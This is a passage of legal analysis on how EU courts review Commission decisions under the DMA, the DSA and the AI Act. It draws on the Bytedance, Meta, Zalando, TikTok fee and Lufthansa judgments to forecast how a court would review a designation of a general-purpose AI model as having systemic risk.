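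Advocate General Biondi delivered an opinion on 15 October and proposed dismissing the appeal. The Court had asked for his view on only part of the case, and had not given judgment by early December. Schrepel (2026) examines the opinion in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi keeps the standard of a high degree of plausibility, which he describes as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" in their ability to rebut the presumption (point 36).

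Under the DMA, the Commission "may" open a market investigation if a company's arguments are strong enough. Biondi thinks it must, because it cannot reject such arguments without investigating them (point 23). This helps companies, but he also agrees that they must submit all their rebuttal evidence with the notification.

These views concern what the company must prove and what the Commission must then do. They do not cover how much freedom judges should leave the Commission when it assesses technical evidence.

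Schrepel finds little legal basis for the standard. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it in only one, the judgment under appeal. In competition law, the authority has to prove an infringement and the company can bring new evidence to court. He considers the DMA the reverse on every point, but blames the legislature's design, not the Advocate General. Schrepel is a critic of the DMA, but his count shows that little case law would support extending the standard to the AI Act.

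### What the missing "manifestly" could mean

The provider would start by arguing that the General Court based its standard on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and that the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". According to Schrepel, Biondi calls the General Court's use of that word "unfortunate" but keeps the standard. If the Court of Justice agrees that "exceptionally" adds little, the high standard depends mostly on "manifestly", and a law without "manifestly" should have a lower standard, most naturally the ordinary test of which conclusion is more likely.

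The Commission could reply that the two clauses serve different purposes. Under the DMA, "manifestly" sets the threshold for a market investigation, after which the company may still be designated a gatekeeper. The AI Act has no such stage. A provider whose arguments succeed leaves the class at once, so Article 52 requires it to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks. On this reading, the legislature left out "manifestly" because there was no investigation to restrict access to, and the omission does not make the provider's task easier.

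Both arguments are reasonable, and they can be combined. The provider would have to prove its whole case, but only to the ordinary standard. For example, a model might be just above the compute threshold, clearly trail the leading models on four respected benchmarks, and come close to them on a fifth. Under Biondi's test, the Commission could point to the fifth result as an easily identifiable weakness and reject the provider's arguments without going further. Under an ordinary standard, it would have to weigh all five results and explain why the fifth mattered more than the other four. The provider could still lose.

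Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject arguments that are insufficiently substantiated "and" that fail to demonstrate the absence of systemic risks. Read strictly, this does not cover a provider that submits serious, well-documented arguments but still leaves the matter in doubt. A court would probably not let such a provider out of the class by default, since the presumption would still apply. But the provider could argue that the Commission must at least ask questions or run tests before rejecting arguments of that quality, much as Biondi thinks it must open a market investigation under the DMA.

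The Commission's guidelines already use "manifestly" for the AI Act, but the dispute over "convincing" in ByteDance's case suggests that a provider could not win just by quoting them. The judges examined the standard the Commission had actually applied rather than the word used to describe it. A provider would therefore have to identify evidence that the Commission rejected only because the doubt it raised was not obvious.

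### Why Messenger stayed in

In the second judgment, *Meta Platforms v European Commission* (2026), Meta first argued that Messenger was Facebook's chat function, not a separate service. The General Court of the European Union disagreed, mainly because most people used Messenger through its own phone app and could keep using it after deactivating their Facebook accounts.

Meta replied that everyone on Messenger had a Facebook account, and that at least 80 percent of Messenger's monthly users also used other parts of Facebook. The judges attributed this overlap to Meta's decision to require a Facebook login. A usage pattern is weak evidence about a product when the company's own design created it. For an AI model, the equivalent might be a low score on tasks that the provider had trained the model to refuse.

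Meta's statements to other audiences also counted against it. Its annual financial report listed Messenger alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its managers had told investors that messaging was a major opportunity to earn money. The court accepted that the classification depends on how users see the service, but considered such documents useful supporting evidence. The Commission is likely to collect similar statements from AI providers, which tend to announce each new model as the best in the world.

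Meta had reported how many phone users entered Messenger through Facebook in their first session of the day, and the Commission, perhaps mistakenly, treated these figures as covering the whole day. The judges held that even if this was a mistake, most people still opened the Messenger app directly for their first session. The Commission had also asked for more detailed data, which Meta said it did not have.

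Meta also failed to rebut the presumption that Messenger was an important gateway. It offered an unexplained figure, survey data from one country and one year, and an annex that it first produced in court. This evidence could not call into question a presumption about the whole EU. A company would make similar mistakes in an AI case if it submitted a benchmark score without the test conditions, or results in a single language from an older version of the model.

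Meta also argued that the Commission had treated the chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn differently from its own. The judges answered that those functions had no separate app and did not work with a deactivated account. They added that the Commission must assess each case individually and is not bound by its decisions about other companies. An AI provider that complains about a rival's undesignated model would have to show that the two models are comparable in the relevant respects.

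### Why Marketplace came out

The Commission designated Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell things, as an online intermediation service, which connects businesses with consumers. The number of business users was therefore crucial. Meta changed the service on 31 July 2023 and published the details on its website. The Commission adopted the designation decision five weeks later.

The General Court annulled this part of the decision because the Commission had looked at earlier years and had not analysed the change. The Commission had also ignored that, by its own proxy for estimating the number of business users, none remained after the change. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) presented the judgment as a setback for the Commission. Such setbacks are rare in this field, since Apple lost its own challenges a month later, as South China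 Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) reported.

Meta could apply the Commission's own measure to the service as it stood on the date of the decision and get zero, so it did not have to offer a better way of counting. Intel had won in much the same way, using the Commission's own figures for Dell.

Meta had notified the Commission on 3 July, four weeks before it changed Marketplace. The strict rule about evidence in ByteDance's case therefore cannot allow the Commission to ignore events between the notification and the decision. A company may lose the right to add arguments it could have made earlier, but the Commission must still base its decision on current facts.

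This could matter a great deal for a finding of frontier capability, because the facts change quickly. If a competitor released a much stronger model five weeks before a designation, the Commission would have to check whether a comparison from the previous winter still held before relying on it. It would also have to consider whether a provider had stopped offering its model to businesses shortly before the decision, since Annex XIII also presumes a high impact on the internal market at 10,000 registered business users. The Commission might conclude that the change was temporary or made no real difference, but it would have to examine the change and say so. A late change would not help a provider against the compute presumption, because it cannot reduce the number of operations already used to train the model.

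Meta made further changes to Marketplace in December 2023 and January 2024. In April 2025, before the judgment, the Commission repealed its designation as a gateway because Marketplace no longer had 10,000 business users. The judges still allowed Meta to continue the case, because a repeal applies only to the future, while an annulment removes the decision from the beginning, and Meta had been subject to the DMA's duties for Marketplace since March 2024 (paragraphs 30 to 33). An AI provider could likewise continue its case after the Commission lifted a designation because the frontier of AI capabilities had advanced. It would still have an interest in showing that its model had never belonged in the class, particularly if it could be fined for the earlier period.

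## Who may fix the counting method for very large online platforms

Meta got Marketplace out of the gatekeeper rules partly because the Commission's own method of counting business users gave zero. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online services, also bases duties on a user count. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, is "very large" once the Commission designates it. It must then assess its systemic risks every year, undergo outside audits and pay a supervisory fee. The Commission designated one AI service, ChatGPT, as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

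The DSA measures a platform's size by its "average monthly active recipients". In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, Garot (2026) lists three uses for the number: companies must publish it every six months, it decides who is designated, and it determines each company's share of the fee. The legislature wrote little about how to count recipients but allowed the Commission to fix a method by delegated act. By July 2026 the Commission had issued only some guidance, in January 2023. Within eight days in September 2025, the General Court ruled on what the lack of a method meant for a designation and for the fee.

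### Zalando's 83 million visitors

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Only the partner side makes it an online platform in the legal sense, because in its own sales it does not store anyone else's information. The Commission designated it a very large online platform in April 2023 based on more than 83 million monthly users, but Zalando said only about 30 million counted.

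Zalando had calculated that number from the value of the goods its partners sold. The General Court rejected the method because the DSA counts the people who are exposed to other sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which of its visitors had seen partners' information. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, both used a single product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as exposed.

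A rough calculation shows why sales were a poor substitute for exposure. Zalando's figures imply that partners accounted for about 37 percent of sales. Suppose they also accounted for 37 percent of the product pages, and that visitors opened pages at random. The share of visitors who had seen at least one partner's page after opening two would be:

1 − 0.63² = 0.60

That is about 50 million people, already above the threshold. (Real shoppers don't browse at random, so the true figure could be lower or higher.)

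The General Court left companies some freedom in how they count users. Many platforms ignore visits shorter than a set minimum, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, and Zalando had chosen 10, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. But a company may not leave out people it knows were exposed just because they have not registered, have bought nothing or have refused cookies. The court accepted that some companies would overestimate their numbers. It saw no harm in this for designation, which depends only on whether a service passes the threshold, whereas an underestimate would defeat the purpose of the law.

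Zalando also argued that such an open counting rule made the law too uncertain to be valid. The judges disagreed. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that they specifically rejected the argument that the missing delegated act made the rule uncertain. Until the Commission adopts that act, each company has to choose a reliable method itself. If some competitors count badly, that is their fault rather than a flaw in the law.

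Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports six grounds of appeal, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The burden of proof complaint is serious because the DSA does not require platforms to track people to count them, and Mason Hayes & Curran observe that a company unable to separate its users without processing more personal data effectively has to overestimate.

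### Records that an AI provider does not keep

A provider might be unable to break down several of the numbers used in the AI Act. Suppose it spends 7 × 10^24 operations on pre-training a model and another 5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data, which it divides between that model and a second one. The compute presumption applies to the first model if all of the data went to it, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, but not if only half did, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24. If the provider kept no record of the division, the Commission could count all of the data, and *Zalando* would support the Commission.

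The same could happen with the threshold of 10,000 registered business users in Annex XIII if a provider cannot tell its business accounts from its private ones. A provider would be wise to settle on a way of telling them apart before anyone asks, since A&L Goodbody report that Zalando was free to count only the exposed visitors if it had a reliable way to do so.

*Zalando* seems to conflict with the *Intel* judgment, in which the General Court told the Commission that a lack of data does not allow it to assume facts. The cases differ partly in who should have had the data. Zalando ran the website and had a legal duty to publish its user numbers, while in *Intel* the Commission had to prove an infringement and filled a gap in its own evidence. Zalando's shared product pages were also a concrete reason to think that any visitor might have seen a partner's goods. The Commission would need a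 comparable reason before it counted all of a provider's synthetic data or all of its accounts. A mere suspicion that the provider was hiding something would be closer to *Intel*.

### The supervisory fees of Meta and TikTok

The supervisory fee pays for the Commission's work under the DSA. The Commission divides its estimated costs among the designated services in proportion to their users, up to a ceiling of 0.05 percent of a provider's worldwide net income. In November 2023 it set the first fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Meta and TikTok then sued.

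For the fee it matters a great deal if companies count differently. Take two platforms that each have 100 million visitors a month and together owe €10 million. One counts everyone who stays for 3 seconds and reports 90 million users. The other requires 45 seconds and reports 60 million. Both are far above the threshold for designation, but the first pays €6 million and the second €4 million for the same audience. (The numbers are invented and leave out the ceiling.)

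The Commission therefore bought estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of using the companies' own numbers. It applied one "common methodology" to every service and attached it as an annex to each fee decision. TikTok objected to nearly all of this, arguing that the Commission should have used the published numbers and, if it doubted them, asked for more information.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court found nothing wrong with a common method. The Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' methods were consistent, and the fee depended on each service's size relative to the others (paragraphs 32 to 34). The Commission could also use outside data, because the rules list three sources of information without ranking them.

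The Commission lost because it had put the method in an annex instead of a delegated act. Article 43(4) of the DSA requires it to lay down the "detailed methodology and procedures" for the fee in a delegated act. It had adopted one, Delegated Regulation 2023/1127, but on counting users the regulation only repeated the three possible sources. The judges held that the count was an essential part of the fee calculation, so the delegated act had to contain at least sufficiently detailed elements of the method (paragraph 45). Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the Parliament or the Council can then object. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by using an annex (paragraph 37).

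The Commission had three main defences:

| The Commission's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| A detailed method in a delegated act would need updating every year | The legislature provided for delegated acts on the user count precisely because markets and technology change |
| The method relied on confidential data from the two firms | The confidential data were not in the annex either, and an individual decision would not protect them better |
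| The annex only explained the reasoning behind each decision | Its wording, content and length showed that it was a general document, meant to apply to every provider |

The court annulled the fee decisions without considering whether the estimates were accurate. But it kept the decisions in effect for the time being, since nobody had shown that the companies did not owe a fee, and a refund would have left the Commission without money for supervision. Reuters' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reported that the companies won but got no money back.

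The Commission has up to twelve months from the day the judgment becomes final to replace the decisions. It appealed in both cases, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026), and both appeals were still pending in July 2026. The twelve months do not begin until the Court of Justice rules. There is no sign yet of a replacement for the fee regulation.

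On 9 September 2025, the day before the fee judgments, A&L Goodbody suggested that the Zalando judgment had eased some of the pressure on the Commission to adopt a delegated act on counting users. Garot thinks that in the fee judgments the General Court in effect turned the Commission's option to set a counting method for designations into a duty, because it insisted that the user count must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. That may go slightly too far, because the duty the court enforced came from the article on fees, and Zalando's designation had survived a week earlier without any delegated act. But a method adopted for the fee would presumably apply to designations too, so the practical result may be the one Garot expects.

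### Whether a test of parity needs a delegated act

The AI Act has its own rules on what the Commission should settle in general terms. They fall somewhere between the two DSA provisions.

| Provision | What it says about a delegated act | Effect of not having one |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 33(3), on designation | The Commission "may" set the counting method | Zalando's designation stood |
| DSA, Article 43(4), on the fee | The Commission "shall" set the detailed method | The fee decisions fell |
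| AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" | No judgment yet |
| AI Act, Article 52(4) | The Commission is empowered to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria | No judgment yet |

Suppose the AI Office writes a 30-page protocol for deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones. It lists eight benchmarks, gives each a weight, fixes the test conditions and treats any model within five points of the leader as a match. The Commission attaches the protocol to each of its first three designations.

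A provider could argue that the protocol has the same defect as the TikTok annex. The protocol would be general in wording, content and length. Under Article 51(3), benchmarks and indicators are to be added by delegated act, not by designation. The protocol would also decide who bears the extra duties, which is at least as important as how companies share a fee. The Commission could hardly reply that benchmarks go out of date too quickly for a delegated act, since Article 51(3) exists to keep the test up to date. The need to keep test questions secret would also be a weak excuse, because a delegated act could describe the kinds of task and the scoring without publishing the questions.

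The Commission would reply that Article 51(1) and Annex XIII already let it evaluate models case by case, without waiting for a delegated act. Article 43(4) of the DSA expressly requires a detailed method, and nothing in Article 51 does. The words "when necessary" also leave the Commission some judgment about timing. *Zalando* helps the Commission, because the judges upheld a designation even though the Commission had never adopted the delegated act the legislature had foreseen.

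For a first designation, the Commission probably has the better argument. It would have to choose some benchmarks to compare two models, and the duty to state reasons requires it to explain that choice. The Commission's position would weaken each time it applied the same weights and cut-off to another model. But using a different method for each provider would also be risky, because companies could complain of unequal treatment. A finding of frontier capability resembles the fee more than Zalando's threshold because it depends on one model's position relative to others, so differences in method can decide the result. The General Court held that the Commission could legitimately want a common method but had to adopt it in the proper form. Once the AI Office has a protocol it intends to keep using, adopting it by delegated act is safer.

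Under Article 290 of the Treaty, a delegated act can supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. The comparison with the most advanced models is arguably essential to the systemic-risk class. A delegated act that replaced it with a fixed score, such as 80 percent on one benchmark, might therefore be unlawful unless the Commission could show that the score still reflected the capabilities of the most advanced models.

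A provider that won on this point would gain more time than one that won because the Commission gave poor reasons. In the fee cases, the Commission cannot adopt new decisions until it has set the method by delegated act (paragraph 64). Under the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. A new designation based on the same protocol could therefore take most of a year.

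The court might still keep the first designation in force in the meantime, as it did with the fees, but the case for doing so would be weaker. Nobody doubted that Meta and TikTok owed some fee, whereas only the annulled designation would place the model in the class. The Commission would have to argue that leaving a possibly systemic risk unsupervised for months is dangerous.

### Holding the Commission to its guidelines

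Guidelines are quicker to adopt than a delegated act, and neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto them. But they have a drawback for the Commission, which the Court of Justice restated in April 2026 in a case about Lufthansa. In 2020 the Commission, applying its published framework for pandemic state aid, had approved about €6 billion of German capital for the airline. Ryanair and Condor sued, and the General Court annulled the approval.

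According to Lexxion's *The Extent of the Discretion of the European Commission*, the Court of Justice found several errors in the General Court's reasoning but upheld the annulment on other grounds. The Court repeated that when the Commission publishes guidelines and announces it will apply them, it "imposes a limit on the exercise of the discretion" it has (paragraph 58). The Commission generally cannot then depart from them without risking a breach of equal treatment or of the legitimate expectations of those who relied on them.

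How strictly guidelines bind the Commission depends on how it worded them. The pandemic framework required the state's return on its investment to rise over time, to encourage Lufthansa to buy the state out, but it also accepted other mechanisms with similar overall effects. The Court held that "similar" did not mean identical, and that judges could intervene only if the Commission's assessment of similarity was manifestly wrong (paragraphs 61 and 62). Guidelines that test whether a model "broadly matches" its rivals would constrain the Commission much less than guidelines that set a five-point limit.

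An AI provider could hold the Commission to its July 2025 guidelines in the same way. If the Commission rejected the arguments of a provider just above 10^25 without considering how far its compute exceeded the threshold, or without first sending a draft decision, the provider could challenge the decision simply because it departed from the guidelines. The Commission can revise the guidelines, but a provider that acted on the old version would have a good claim to have its conduct judged under that version.

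The rule is less useful where the guidelines interpret the Act. The Commission had wide discretion over the aid to Lufthansa and could limit that discretion, but it has no discretion over what Article 52 means. If the Court of Justice decided that a provider with a very efficient frontier model must notify even below the threshold, the footnote in the guidelines that currently spares the provider from notifying could not change that. The footnote should still protect the provider from a fine for the period when the provider relied on it, or at least reduce the fine.

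The rule also does not help the Commission defend the word "manifestly" in the guidelines, because that word limits the provider's right to rebut the compute presumption, not the Commission's own discretion.

In the Lufthansa judgment, the Court recalled that the Commission must examine exceptional circumstances that a member state puts forward, even if the Commission's guidelines do not cover them (paragraph 59). That rule comes from state aid law, but the duty of careful examination supports a similar rule for AI models. A provider whose finished model turned out far weaker than it had forecast at notification could invoke that duty if the Commission relied on its guidelines to ignore the new results.

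## How much deference a finding of frontier capability would receive

No EU court has reviewed a finding of frontier capability. The nearest judgments concern microscopes, mergers, pigments, banks and online platforms, and they do not support one level of deference for the whole decision. To find that a model matches the most advanced ones, the Commission must interpret the law, establish facts, choose tests, weigh the results and sometimes decide whether to act. Judges would probably defer more on some of these steps than on others, so a provider's chances of success depend heavily on which step it challenges.

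The table gives a forecast for each step, inferred from cases on other subjects.

| Part of the finding | Likely review | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "match or exceed" and "most advanced" | Full: the Commission's reading must be correct, not just reasonable | *Fincantieri*, on whether subcontractors count |
| Training compute, test scores, release dates | Full, but mostly on points the provider raises | *Intel*; *Meta*, on the changes to Marketplace |
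| The choice of tests | Light on which tests, close on what the Commission considered when choosing them | *Norddeutsche Landesbank*; the titanium dioxide case |
| The weighing of the results | Light: the provider must show that the conclusion is implausible | *Crédit lyonnais* |
| The final judgment on systemic risk | Lightest, where the Commission has a real choice | *Pfizer*; *Crédit lyonnais* |

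### Law and facts

Ibáñez Colomo (2022) explains in *Law, Policy, Expertise* that an EU authority's reading of a law must be correct, not just reasonable, and that the judges' view prevails even if the text could have more than one meaning. He contrasts this with the American *Chevron* doctrine, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024 and under which courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The General Court will therefore decide for itself whether a model must equal the leaders in every area to match them, as a provider might argue, and whether "most advanced" covers models that nobody sells in the EU.

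It is harder to say who decides how close a model must come. Whether "match" allows any gap is a question of law, but the size of the gap, say three points or five, looks more like an appraisal, and an old case about tractors supports the Commission here. British tractor makers shared sales figures so detailed that, in the Commission's view, a company could work out its rivals' sales wherever the total was below ten machines. John Deere called the figure of ten "incomprehensible". Kalintiri (2016) recounts in *What's in a Name?* that both EU courts treated the figure as a complex appraisal and upheld it. She infers that when such an appraisal requires a numerical threshold, the Commission has some leeway in setting it.

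Judges could still remove that leeway by defining "match" more precisely. Suppose the Court of Justice held that one model matches another when their results differ by no more than the tests' margin of error. The Commission would then have to calculate that margin and could no longer choose how close the results must be. Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union gives judges the power to say what the law is. Kalintiri counts this power among three "aces" they can use to reduce the Commission's leeway, along with economic theory and the review of evidence.

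The Commission should expect no deference on the facts, however laborious they are to establish. Kalintiri distinguishes difficult assessments from complex ones. The General Court once called a case about cement "particularly complex" in its facts, but still treated it as an ordinary application of the law. Adding up the compute used in a training run spread over nine months and four data centres may be very hard, but it becomes an appraisal only if records are missing and someone has to estimate the total.

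Test scores are facts, but comparing them assumes that the models were tested under comparable conditions. In *AKZO*, the Commission found that a company had discriminated by quoting a competitor's customers better prices than it charged its own. The Court of Justice rejected the finding because the two groups of customers were not comparable. A court could reject a comparison of models for the same reason if the Commission had allowed one model more tools or more attempts than the other.

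### Tests, weights and the decision to designate

The Commission will have more freedom in choosing the tests. In *MyTravel* (2008), the General Court gave it latitude in choosing econometric instruments, as long as its choices were not "manifestly contrary to the accepted rules of economic discipline" and it applied the instruments consistently. The AI equivalent would be benchmarks that evaluators in the field take seriously, run in the same way for every model. *MyTravel* may be a little too generous as a precedent, because the company was claiming damages, which an authority has to pay only for a serious error.

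The Commission may choose what to compare a model with, but it cannot assume that its choice is representative. In *United Brands*, it used the price of bananas in Ireland to show that prices in other countries were unfairly high. It lost that part of the case because it had not shown that the Irish prices were typical. If the Commission compared a provider's model with a single rival, it would similarly have to show that the rival is representative of "the most advanced" models, in the plural.

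Article 51(1)(a) also requires "appropriate" tools and methodologies. A court would probably define "appropriate" in general terms, for instance by requiring that a tool measure capability rather than popularity, and leave the choice of tools to the Commission. In the text published by the European Commission, this requirement appears in route (a), for models that the Act classifies automatically, but not in route (b), for designations. The Commission would gain little by pointing this out, since the test under route (b) is whether a model is equivalent to those in route (a).

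Annex XIII does not assign weights to its criteria, but they may not count equally. The European Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. If autonomy were decisive, judges would concentrate on the evidence for it, as they did on the rat study in the titanium dioxide case.

Often, nobody has to judge systemic risk separately, because a model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission does have discretion under Article 52(4), where it "may" designate a model on the basis of Annex XIII. If three similar models qualify, for example, it can decide which to deal with first. Kalintiri notes that judges usually check such policy choices against general principles of law, fundamental rights and proportionality.

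Mendes would like the law to play a larger part here than it does in the recent judgments. She prefers the approach of the European Ombudsman, who judges an authority's choices against its legal mandate. A judge who followed that example might ask why the Commission had tested a model on programming but on nothing related to public health or fundamental rights, which the Act includes in its definition of systemic risk.

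### What would raise or lower the scrutiny

Courts tend to defer less as a field matures. They still call market definition in competition law a complex appraisal, but Kalintiri observes that decades of decisions have given the Commission an established method for it, and that judges have often checked the result very closely. There is no established method for comparing AI models, and one will be slow to develop because the group of models used for comparison keeps changing. The courts may therefore defer more to the Commission in the first provider's challenge than in later ones. But a changing group also gives the Commission more to overlook, as it overlooked the changes to Marketplace in *Meta*.

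Disagreement among experts can help either the Commission or its challenger. In a case about transatlantic shipping, the General Court gave the Commission a broad margin because economists disagreed about how exposed the market was to new competitors. In *General Electric*, a merger case, economists disagreed about whether a company with a wide range of products would have an incentive to sell them in discounted bundles, and the court held that the Commission could not infer the incentive directly from the theory. The rulings are compatible because the Commission may take a side in a scientific dispute but still needs evidence that the theory fits the case. Even if it believed that training compute predicts capability well, it would need evidence about the particular model whenever the compute presumption did not apply.

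Support from the scientific panel would help the Commission mainly by showing that qualified experts had considered the relevant factors. It would not excuse the panel's own omissions, as the titanium dioxide case shows. If the Commission went against the panel, the courts would scrutinise its finding more closely, as *Pfizer* shows.

The compute presumption does not change how closely judges look. It decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 400 test questions correctly and the leading model answers 84 percent. The standard error of the gap is:

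√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 400) = 0.027

The measured gap is four points, but the true one could plausibly lie anywhere between nine points behind and one point ahead. If "match" allows a gap of five points, the chance that the model matches is about 64 percent. If it allows three, the chance is about 36 percent. (This treats the two results as independent and ignores everything else anyone knows about the models.)

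Below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to prove the match, presumably by showing that it is more likely than not. It would succeed with a five-point limit but fail with a three-point one. Above the threshold, the provider has to prove that there is no match. With a three-point limit, it would succeed under the ordinary standard, but a 64 percent chance of no match would probably be too low if the courts applied the "high degree of plausibility" standard from *Bytedance*.

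Precaution would matter mostly in setting the size of that limit. Krajewski, in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, points out that the amount of proof experts demand before they accept that a risk justifies action reflects value judgements, and that some experts are more precautionary than others. An official who thinks it worse to miss a frontier model than to classify a weaker one as frontier would prefer a limit of five points to one of three. If that is the real reason for the limit, the Commission has to say so, given what happened to the levy in *Norddeutsche Landesbank*. It would then have to persuade the court that the Act allows precaution at this stage, which is a question of law.

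A fine would probably lead the courts to scrutinize the finding more closely than anything else would. The provider would get the benefit of the doubt, as Intel did, and the judges could change the amount of the fine. The provider could also rely directly on the right to an effective remedy, as the Court of Justice applied it to two makers of copper tubes.

### The case for a hard look

The Commission fined KME and Chalkor for taking part in cartels. On appeal, the companies argued that the General Court had deferred so heavily to the Commission that it had denied them the effective judicial remedy guaranteed by Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011, but it held that judges must examine the law and the facts in depth, even where the Commission has a margin of discretion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court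 of Justice upholds the judgments of the General Court*, 2011).

The Court was discussing the factors that determine a fine, so the Commission could argue that the principle does not cover designations. But Article 47 applies to violations of any right under EU law. The Court relied on the Charter alone, although the companies had invoked the European Convention on Human Rights as well.

Ibáñez Colomo gives a reason for close review that could apply beyond fines. In competition law, the Commission both investigates a company and decides the case, so lawyers consider full review by independent judges indispensable. (The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in Italy in *Menarini* in 2011.) The Commission would also have both roles in a dispute about a model, because its AI Office would run the tests and the Commission would decide what they proved.

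Close review may also take less technical skill than the phrase "manifest error" suggests. Kalintiri went through the competition judgments to see what had actually gone wrong when the Commission lost, and found four kinds of defect:

- The Commission got an important fact wrong.
- It left out a relevant factor. In *Airtours*, a merger of tour operators, it relied on stable market shares but ignored growth through acquisitions.
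- It relied on an irrelevant factor. In the same case it asked whether small operators could grow big enough to rival the four largest, when the question was whether they could add capacity if holidays ran short.
- Its evidence did not meet the standard of proof.

A judge can check whether the Commission got a fact wrong, missed a relevant factor or relied on an irrelevant one without deciding how capable a model is. Reviewing whether the evidence is sufficient is harder, because a judge who holds that accurate and complete test results do not prove frontier capability has to form a view of what they do prove. In *Crédit lyonnais*, decided seven years after Kalintiri's article, the Court of Justice objected when the General Court did something very similar.

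Under the copper tube judgments, judges work from the evidence the applicant puts forward and do not have to re-examine the whole file on their own initiative. A provider that calls the Commission's tests unreliable without explaining why could not complain if the review was brief.

### The case for checking only the process

Krajewski doubts that the EU courts can go much further than they do now. Their judges are generalists, and in a field with uncertainty there may be no single right answer. Some specialist knowledge is also tacit, and so hard to convey to a court. An experienced evaluator might see at once that a model scored badly because of a poorly written prompt, but have trouble proving it to someone who has never run such a test. Krajewski also warns that a judgment can discuss the evidence at length without reviewing it thoroughly.

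He also describes a bias in the evidence judges hear. The rules on who can sue favour regulated companies, so the courts see mainly scientific information from industry. In a dispute over a designation, the provider would bring its own engineers and test results. The people at risk if a dangerous model escaped supervision would rarely take part, so the Commission would have to represent their interests.

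Some legal scholars whom Krajewski cites are more optimistic because they see scientific reasoning as a refined kind of common sense, which judges can check for consistency like any other argument. This may work well when two parts of a decision contradict each other, but it works less well when both sides give consistent accounts and the judge needs knowledge of the field to choose between them.

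If judges reviewed only the process, they would ask whether the Commission used competent people, heard the provider, considered everything relevant and explained its conclusion. This would still be a serious test, since the Commission lost both the Munich microscope case and the titanium dioxide case on such points.

To keep the authorities in check, Krajewski looks to safeguards outside the courts, including more transparency, and examines appeal boards on which specialists sit beside lawyers. He considers the European Chemicals Agency's board one of the most successful such experiments. The AI Act has no such board for models, so if judges looked only at the process, no independent body would have to ask whether a designation was right. That is a good reason to want more scrutiny from the General Court than Krajewski thinks it can reliably provide.

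The two positions lead to different results in only a few cases. A court following either would annul a designation that relied on a wrong compute figure or ignored a test. They differ when the Commission gets every fact right and discusses every test, but finds that a model matches the leaders although it clearly trails them on nine tests out of ten. A judge who reviewed only the process would have to uphold that finding, while one who also reviewed the substance would annul it, and could do so even under *Crédit lyonnais* by explaining why the conclusion was manifestly wrong. Neither judge should intervene if the model trailed on five tests and kept up on the other five.

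### Systemic risk as a flexible category

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty about general-purpose models a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is "recursive" because it measures models against other models rather than a fixed ability. Annex XIII does not specify whether the Commission must use all the criteria or may select some. The classification is also binary, whereas the Act's rules for AI systems vary with the level of risk. In Carey's view, systemic risk is therefore an open-ended, shifting category that gives providers little guidance in advance.

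This flexibility probably gives the Commission more discretion over its choice of method, but leaves its discretion more open to challenge in another respect. If the law sets no weights, a provider cannot complain that the Commission used the wrong ones, and *Zalando* shows that the courts tolerate considerable openness in a legal test.

But judges do not defer to the Commission on what vague legal terms mean. The Commission would also have to justify its own method without the regulation that protected the Single Resolution Board, and the procedural guarantees in the Munich microscope judgment would matter even more.

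Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by sparing small fish. Experts later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones. A designation of an AI model would survive a later change in the science, because it would be judged as of the date it was made. But a new designation would be vulnerable to challenge if the Commission still used a method that researchers had abandoned.

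Carey also notes that developers play a large part in defining systemic risk, because they assess their own models and help write the Code of Practice. This could slightly weaken the Commission's claim to deference, which rests largely on its own expertise. If the AI Office had simply adopted the industry's tests, a provider could reasonably question whether the finding reflected any expert judgment by the Commission that deserved deference.

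### The forecast the cases support best

The judgments best support a forecast that the courts would review a finding closely up to the point where the Commission starts to weigh the results, and defer from there on. Predicting deference throughout, based on *Fincantieri*, would ignore how often authorities have lost because they left something out. Close review throughout has some support, since the General Court did not use the limited-review formula in *Bytedance* and Ibáñez Colomo thinks the doctrine of complex assessments has lost importance. But in 2023 the Court of Justice set aside his clearest example, the General Court's judgment in *CK Telecoms*. It also corrected the General Court for going too far in its review in *Crédit lyonnais* that year, and again over titanium dioxide in 2025.

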